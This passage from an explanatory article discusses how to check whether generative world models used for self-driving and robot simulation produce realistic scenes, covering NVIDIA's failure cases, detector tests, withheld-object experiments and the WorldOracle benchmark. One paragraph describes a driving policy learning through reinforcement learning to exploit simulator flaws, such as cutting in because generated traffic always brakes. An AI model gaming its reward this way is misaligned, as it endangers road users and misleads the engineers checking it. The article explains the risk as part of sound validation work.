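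This matters to a driving company choosing between versions of its software. The version with 20,000 training steps looks best on conventional images, but the one with 15,000 looks best on generated images. The test can't show which choice is right, because NVIDIA ran the trials only in simulation and not on a real robot.

The experiment shows that a policy trained on real images can act on generated ones and complete a task. But a robotaxi company needs to know whether the policy's success rate in the simulator predicts its success rate in reality, and the experiment doesn't show that. Driving is also harder to simulate in some ways, because the robot's simulator tracked the apple exactly and supplied exact depths, whereas the World Model may have to generate both an object and its lidar returns.

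NVIDIA also published failures of the image model. In one, the simulated robot held a shoe in its raised hand, but the generated image showed the shoe on the table, where the text prompt had placed it. In another, the model added boxes to an empty warehouse floor. A driving simulator with similar faults could fail to show a pedestrian standing in the lane, or add an obstacle to a clear road.

### Whether generated data helps with training

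Developers can also check whether generated data improves a detector. They train one detector on real data and another on the same data plus generated examples, then test both on real recordings. When Cheng and colleagues added generated trucks carrying trees to their training set, their detector found far more real trucks of this kind.

If a detector improves after training on generated data, that is only limited evidence that the data is realistic. The detector can learn what a loaded truck looks like from examples whose distances are slightly wrong, but those errors could change the outcome of a safety test. Realistic data may also bring no improvement if the real training set already has plenty of similar scenes.

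Waymo also trains the Driver inside its simulator through reinforcement learning, which rewards good driving and penalises bad driving. The Driver can learn habits that work only because of a flaw in the simulation. For example, if generated traffic always brakes for a car that cuts in, cutting in earns rewards it would not earn on a real road. More tests in the same simulator would not expose the habit, so Waymo has to check the trained Driver on real recordings and on the road.

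Waymo's researchers were studying how to test generators and driving software together before the World Model. Wang and colleagues cite *Drive&Gen* (2025), a paper on this subject by several of the same people. Waymo has not published results from such joint tests for the World Model.

### Events without a real recording

None of the checks that use real data work for the scenes that make the World Model most interesting, such as the elephant encounter. Readers discussing Waymo's announcement on the forum Hacker News asked how anyone would know whether the output was right for a road covered with 5-millimetre ball bearings. That example involves more than the sensors, because the car would also lose its grip.

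Wang and colleagues at Waymo argue that scenarios generated from scratch often contain physically implausible movement and sensor data too poor for validating a driving system. They were criticising earlier research and arguing for converting real dashcam footage instead, but the same criticism applies to a tornado scene generated from a text prompt.

The test suggested earlier, withholding lidar recordings of a familiar object such as a horse from training, gives a partial answer. A second version of the model, trained with those recordings, would provide a baseline. If its distances to the horse's surface were wrong by an average of 10 centimetres, and those from the version trained without the recordings by 40, the missing recordings would account for the extra 30.

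Repeating this test with mobility scooters, fallen trees and other objects would show how the error grows as objects become less like those in the training data. Each withheld type requires another training run, and an elephant may still differ from every type tested. But the results would give an estimate of the error, which a demonstration can't provide.

Some rare objects can be measured away from the road. Waymo could scan an elephant in a zoo to measure its shape and how strongly its skin reflects the laser, then insert the lidar returns from the scan into a real street recording. A tornado is harder to measure because engineers could test dust, heavy rain and moving debris separately, but they would still not know how the sensors respond to all of them together.

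Developers can also check an invented scene for internal consistency. If the scene has an elephant on the road, for example, the elephant should stay the same size in metres as the car approaches, its feet should stay on the road, and the surfaces behind it should disappear and reappear at the right moments. A scene can pass these tests and still be wrong, for instance if the elephant is consistently 20% too small.

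Engineers can vary any property that remains unknown. They might generate 100 versions of the encounter with different sizes, skin reflectivity and proportions of missing lidar returns. If the Driver stops safely in all of them, the exact skin reflectivity probably doesn't matter much. If it stops in only 60, the result depends on a property that nobody has measured, and engineers know what to measure next.

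A biased outcome is harder to detect than a badly shaped animal. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) describes WorldOracle, a benchmark that gives world models the starting image and exact movements of a real robot, then compares the generated result with the real outcome. In one case, the real arm missed a piece of fruit, but the generated video showed the gripper lifting it. Seven leading models regularly made this kind of error. Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arm but 45.4 for the object it was handling.

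O’Shei attributes the errors to training recordings in which the robot usually succeeds. Driving logs have a similar imbalance, since nearly all recorded lane changes end without a collision. A model trained on them might generate a near miss where a real car would have been hit. Several Hacker News readers raised this concern about the World Model, though none had evidence that it happens.

The WorldOracle method would also work for driving. A developer could start the simulator from the first seconds of recordings of real crashes and near-collisions, supply the recorded steering and braking, and count how often the generated scene ends the way the real one did. The recordings would have to stay out of the training data, and the layout could not specify the other vehicles' later positions, because that would reveal the outcome.
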